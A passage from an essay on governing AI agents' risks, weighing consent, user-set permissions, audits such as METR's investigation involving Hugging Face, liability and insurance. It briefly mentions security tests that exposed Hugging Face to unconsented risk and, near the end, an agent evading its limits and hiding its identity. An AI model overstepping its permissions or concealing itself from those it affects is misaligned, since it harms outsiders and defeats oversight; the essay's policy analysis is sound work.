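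The three views differ on the risk to Hugging Face. Someone who adds up harms could defend risky security tests if the tests prevented enough attacks elsewhere. On the consent view, the risk was unjustified because the company hadn't agreed to it. On the third view, Hugging Face might share in the general benefit of safer models, but that is a weak justification for a risk it didn't know about and wasn't promised compensation for.

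The third view seems the most workable for everyday business risks because it considers who bears the harm without giving every outsider a veto. It works less well when money can't repair the harm, as with a death or a leaked medical record, where the case for requiring consent or banning the use outright is stronger. It also requires someone other than the deployer to judge whether an arrangement is fair, because deployers can easily convince themselves that their own is fair.

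### The case for letting users choose

If an agent's mistakes affect only its user, the ethical problem mostly disappears, because the person who bears the risk also accepts it. Users also differ in ways that no central rule can capture. Suppose an error would cost either of two users $1,000. One is busy and loses $20 worth of time on each review, so the agent should escalate to her when it is less than 98% sure. The other has more free time and loses only $1 per review, so his threshold is 99.9%. A single rule would waste her time or expose him to more risk than he wants.

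Tencent already lets each user or organisation set default permissions for a project, so a prototype with no access to live systems can have looser rules than a project that handles passwords. IMDA would let users add their own limits, but not let them give an agent more authority than they have.

But users often don't know what they are accepting, and many click through prompts to get rid of them. Bahidika imagines a person who gives an assistant access to their email and bank account. The assistant then misreads a vague instruction and sends money to the wrong recipient. Bahidika assigns the user some responsibility but puts most of it on the developer, for shipping a product that accepted such permissions without requiring approval for transfers. Users also can't accept risks on behalf of other people. A sensible compromise is to let users tighten any limit, but loosen one only if they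 would bear the loss themselves and the software has told them plainly what they could lose.

### Making deciders count other people's losses

A countersignature is the easiest remedy to introduce. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring scheme, the head of a business line sets an agent's impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. This helps when a department underrates a risk that head office would pay for. It does much less for outsiders, because both signatories work for the same company. They could each calculate the 95% threshold in the email example correctly and still approve the agent. The second signature would help suppliers only if company policy required the risk officer to count their losses.

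Outside auditors have less reason to favour the company, provided they don't depend on it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the US Senate for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models, and for safety standards set by government rather than AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But if developers can choose their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

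The Hugging Face investigation had a milder form of this problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, which a company that might be hit next would most want to know. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether a developer's countermeasures would address the root causes, and that such investigations could take weeks or months.

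Liability directly raises what an error costs the deployer. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, review pays for itself once an error costs the deployer $250. The deployer already loses $100 per error, so it would start reviewing if it expected to pay $150 of the suppliers' $900 loss, or one-sixth. Even imperfect liability can therefore change behaviour, but if only one supplier in ten sued and won, the deployer would expect to pay $90 and would still skip the review. Outsiders often can't sue because they don't know whose agent harmed them or can't get the logs, so rules about evidence may matter as much as rules about fault.

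Lawmakers also have to choose whom to hold liable. A developer can correct a flaw for every customer at once, while a deployer can add a check where the flaw would do the most damage. If only one of them is liable, the other has less reason to act. Bahidika would divide responsibility according to control, so developers would answer for foreseeable failures, deployers for how they configured the agent, and users for the goals they set. Failures that nobody could have foreseen would fall to whoever can best insure against them, usually the deployer. This is a reasonable starting point, though the parties will argue about which failures were foreseeable.

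Insurance makes sure there is money to pay claims. Without it, a start-up with $50,000 in the bank has little financial reason to distinguish between an error that costs outsiders $100,000 and one that costs them $10 million, since either would bankrupt it. Insurance can also encourage review if the premium depends on whether the work is reviewed. Suppose the deployer in the email example is liable for all of its suppliers' losses. An insurer would have to charge at least $18 per unreviewed email but almost nothing for a reviewed one, so the deployer would save money by reviewing. If the premium were the same either way, the deployer would go back to skipping reviews. Insurers also need enough data to set a price, and some have tried to exclude AI risks altogether.

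The people affected can sometimes protect themselves if they have a say beforehand. A supplier could insist in its contract that the company phone it before changing its bank details. Companies could also give outsiders a human contact who can stop an agent, as IMDA recommends for users who are unhappy with an agent's decision. IMDA wants every agent to have a verifiable identity tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. If agents also had to show that identity to the outside systems they use, a company under attack might learn sooner whom to call, although an agent evading its limits might hide its identity.

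Outsiders should have a say but not complete control, because they have a bias of their own. A supplier who bears the losses but none of the review costs would want a person to check every email, even from an agent that errs once in a million. Suppliers know best what an error would cost them, and they should be able to challenge the deployer's figure. But whoever sets the threshold has to count the $5 review cost too.
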